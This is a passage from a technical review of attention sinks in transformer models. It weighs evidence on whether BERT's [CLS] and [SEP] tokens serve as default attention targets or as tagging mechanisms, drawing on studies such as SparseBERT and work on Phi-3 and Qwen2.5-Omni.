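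The 15% loss has several possible causes. The ranker calculates its score from the final [CLS] vector, so deleting [CLS] would take away the vector it was trained to use. Deleting [SEP] removes a boundary marker, any content at that position, and a default target for attention. Qiao and colleagues report the result in one sentence and don't separate the effects of removing each token. The loss shows that a model fine-tuned with these tokens depends on them, which both the no-op reading and the summary explanation would predict.

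*Integral Transformer* (2025) cites a finding by Han and colleagues (2024) that large left-to-right models perform worse when special tokens and punctuation are dropped from the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values a model reuses as it generates text. Dropping a token removes its value and also shifts its share of attention onto other tokens, so this finding leaves the same ambiguity about which change hurts performance.

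To find which attention positions matter, *SparseBERT* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2021) trained BERT-base together with a learned number between 0 and 1 for each cell of a head's attention map. The number controls whether the cell stays open. Cells for neighboring tokens came out as most important, and those for [CLS] and [SEP] were also important. But a token that heads attend to by default would get a high number even if it supplied no information, because closing its cells would push attention onto the words.

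The least important cells were those on the diagonal, where a token attends to itself. Shi and colleagues then trained BERT without these cells, and its average GLUE score was 83.9, compared with 83.8 for ordinary BERT. Removing the same number of randomly chosen cells gave 83.4.

Shi and colleagues do not discuss what this result implies for [SEP]. A single-sentence input has only one [SEP], which in this model cannot attend to itself. Yet the model did slightly better than ordinary BERT on the two single-sentence tasks (93.8 against 92.9 on SST-2, and 63.1 against 62.1 on CoLA). BERT can evidently do without [SEP]'s attention to itself, which is easy to explain if that attention is a default that can move to another token.

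In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (November 2026) blocked chosen attention links in Laya, a model built on ModernBERT-large. Laya answers a question about a text by scoring several options, each with its own marker token. To block a link, they set its attention score to minus infinity before softmax, so the remaining weights still sum to 1. This intervention is suitable for testing a default attention target, but they never blocked [SEP] or [CLS] separately.

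One of their tests blocked attention from the option markers to the text and its closing [SEP] in all 28 layers, and accuracy stayed at 90.3%. The question was about the text, so information from the text must have reached the markers through other tokens. Information from the closing [SEP] could have taken a similar route, so the test does not show that this [SEP] is empty. The input also contains two more [SEP] tokens, which the markers could still use as defaults.

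A better test would compare the damage from blocking attention to every [SEP] in the input, setting the value vectors of [SEP] to zero, and swapping those vectors between texts. If only blocking caused damage, that would indicate that [SEP] is a default target for attention.

### Sinks that mark tokens

Some recent work on other transformers describes sinks that do more than switch a head off. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) examined Phi-3 Medium, a left-to-right model from Microsoft. In one head of layer 3, later tokens attend to one of two sinks. The head's outputs fall into groups according to the sink, and a similar grouping is still visible in layer 17. Zhang, Khan and Papyan call this "catch, tag, and release". A set of tokens attends to the same sink, which adds the same vector to each, and later layers can then use that vector to distinguish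 the set from other tokens.

They also construct a small left-to-right model that does this with a [SEP] token. Its input is a list of numbers with [SEP] somewhere among them, and it has to output the average of the numbers after [SEP]. It works as follows:

1. The model represents a number x as (x, −1) and [SEP] as (0, −s), where s is large.
2. Attention scores are dot products. A number after [SEP] has a score of s for [SEP] and much lower scores for other numbers, so nearly all its attention goes to [SEP].
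3. The value vector of [SEP] is (0, s), and the residual connection adds it to the number's own vector. With s = 100, a 5 after [SEP] becomes about (5, 99). A 5 before [SEP] cannot attend to it and becomes (5, 0).
4. The second attention layer spreads its weight evenly over the tokens with a large second entry and averages their first entries.

The value vector of [SEP] is the same for every list, so it contains nothing about the numbers. But the vector has a large norm, and the model would fail without it. The information lies in which tokens attend to [SEP], as with head R in the table above. According to the abstract, simple tasks such as averaging "necessitate" this mechanism, but the theorem proves only that a model with these settings solves the task. Zhang, Khan and Papyan suggest that the off-switch explanation is right for sinks at the first token, and that tagging describes sinks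 that form later in the text.

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, argue that a sink's value vector can have a function even when it is short. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni, a left-to-right model for video, audio and text. The sink's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, but some of its entries stand out from the rest. Because most tokens attend strongly to the sink, they treat its value as a shared bias that the head adds at every position. When they rotated head outputs at other positions toward the sink's value vector, keeping the length of each output fixed, accuracy on three parts of a video benchmark rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

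Yoo and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.76 raised overall accuracy by 1.4%, while removing one with a score of 0.78 lowered it by 3.9%. They conclude that heads with strong sinks are not always redundant. That is right, but it doesn't show that the sink's value is what matters, because removing a head also removes whatever it takes from other tokens. Under the no-op reading, a head with a strong sink would be idle for most tokens but still useful for a few.

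Another experiment by Yoo and colleagues is closer to BERT's situation. A sink at the start of the text in a left-to-right model normally can't attend to what follows. They lifted this restriction for the sink, from the layer where it forms to the second-to-last layer. Its outputs stayed nearly identical, and accuracy rose by no more than 0.25 points. So in this model, the sink stays almost fixed even when it can attend to the rest of the text. But BERT's [SEP] could attend to the text throughout training, so it may have learned to use it.

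The arithmetic of tagging applies to any attention head, although none of these results comes from BERT. In a two-text input, a BERT head could mark the segments by having tokens in text 1 attend to the first [SEP] and tokens in text 2 to the second, provided the two [SEP] tokens have different transformed vectors. This would be mostly redundant, because BERT's input already includes a learned vector for each segment. A tag must also be long enough to stand out from the token's own vector, and the heads that attend most to [SEP] tend to have the shortest transformed vectors for it. Tagging is therefore more plausible in heads that give [SEP] a moderate share of their attention.
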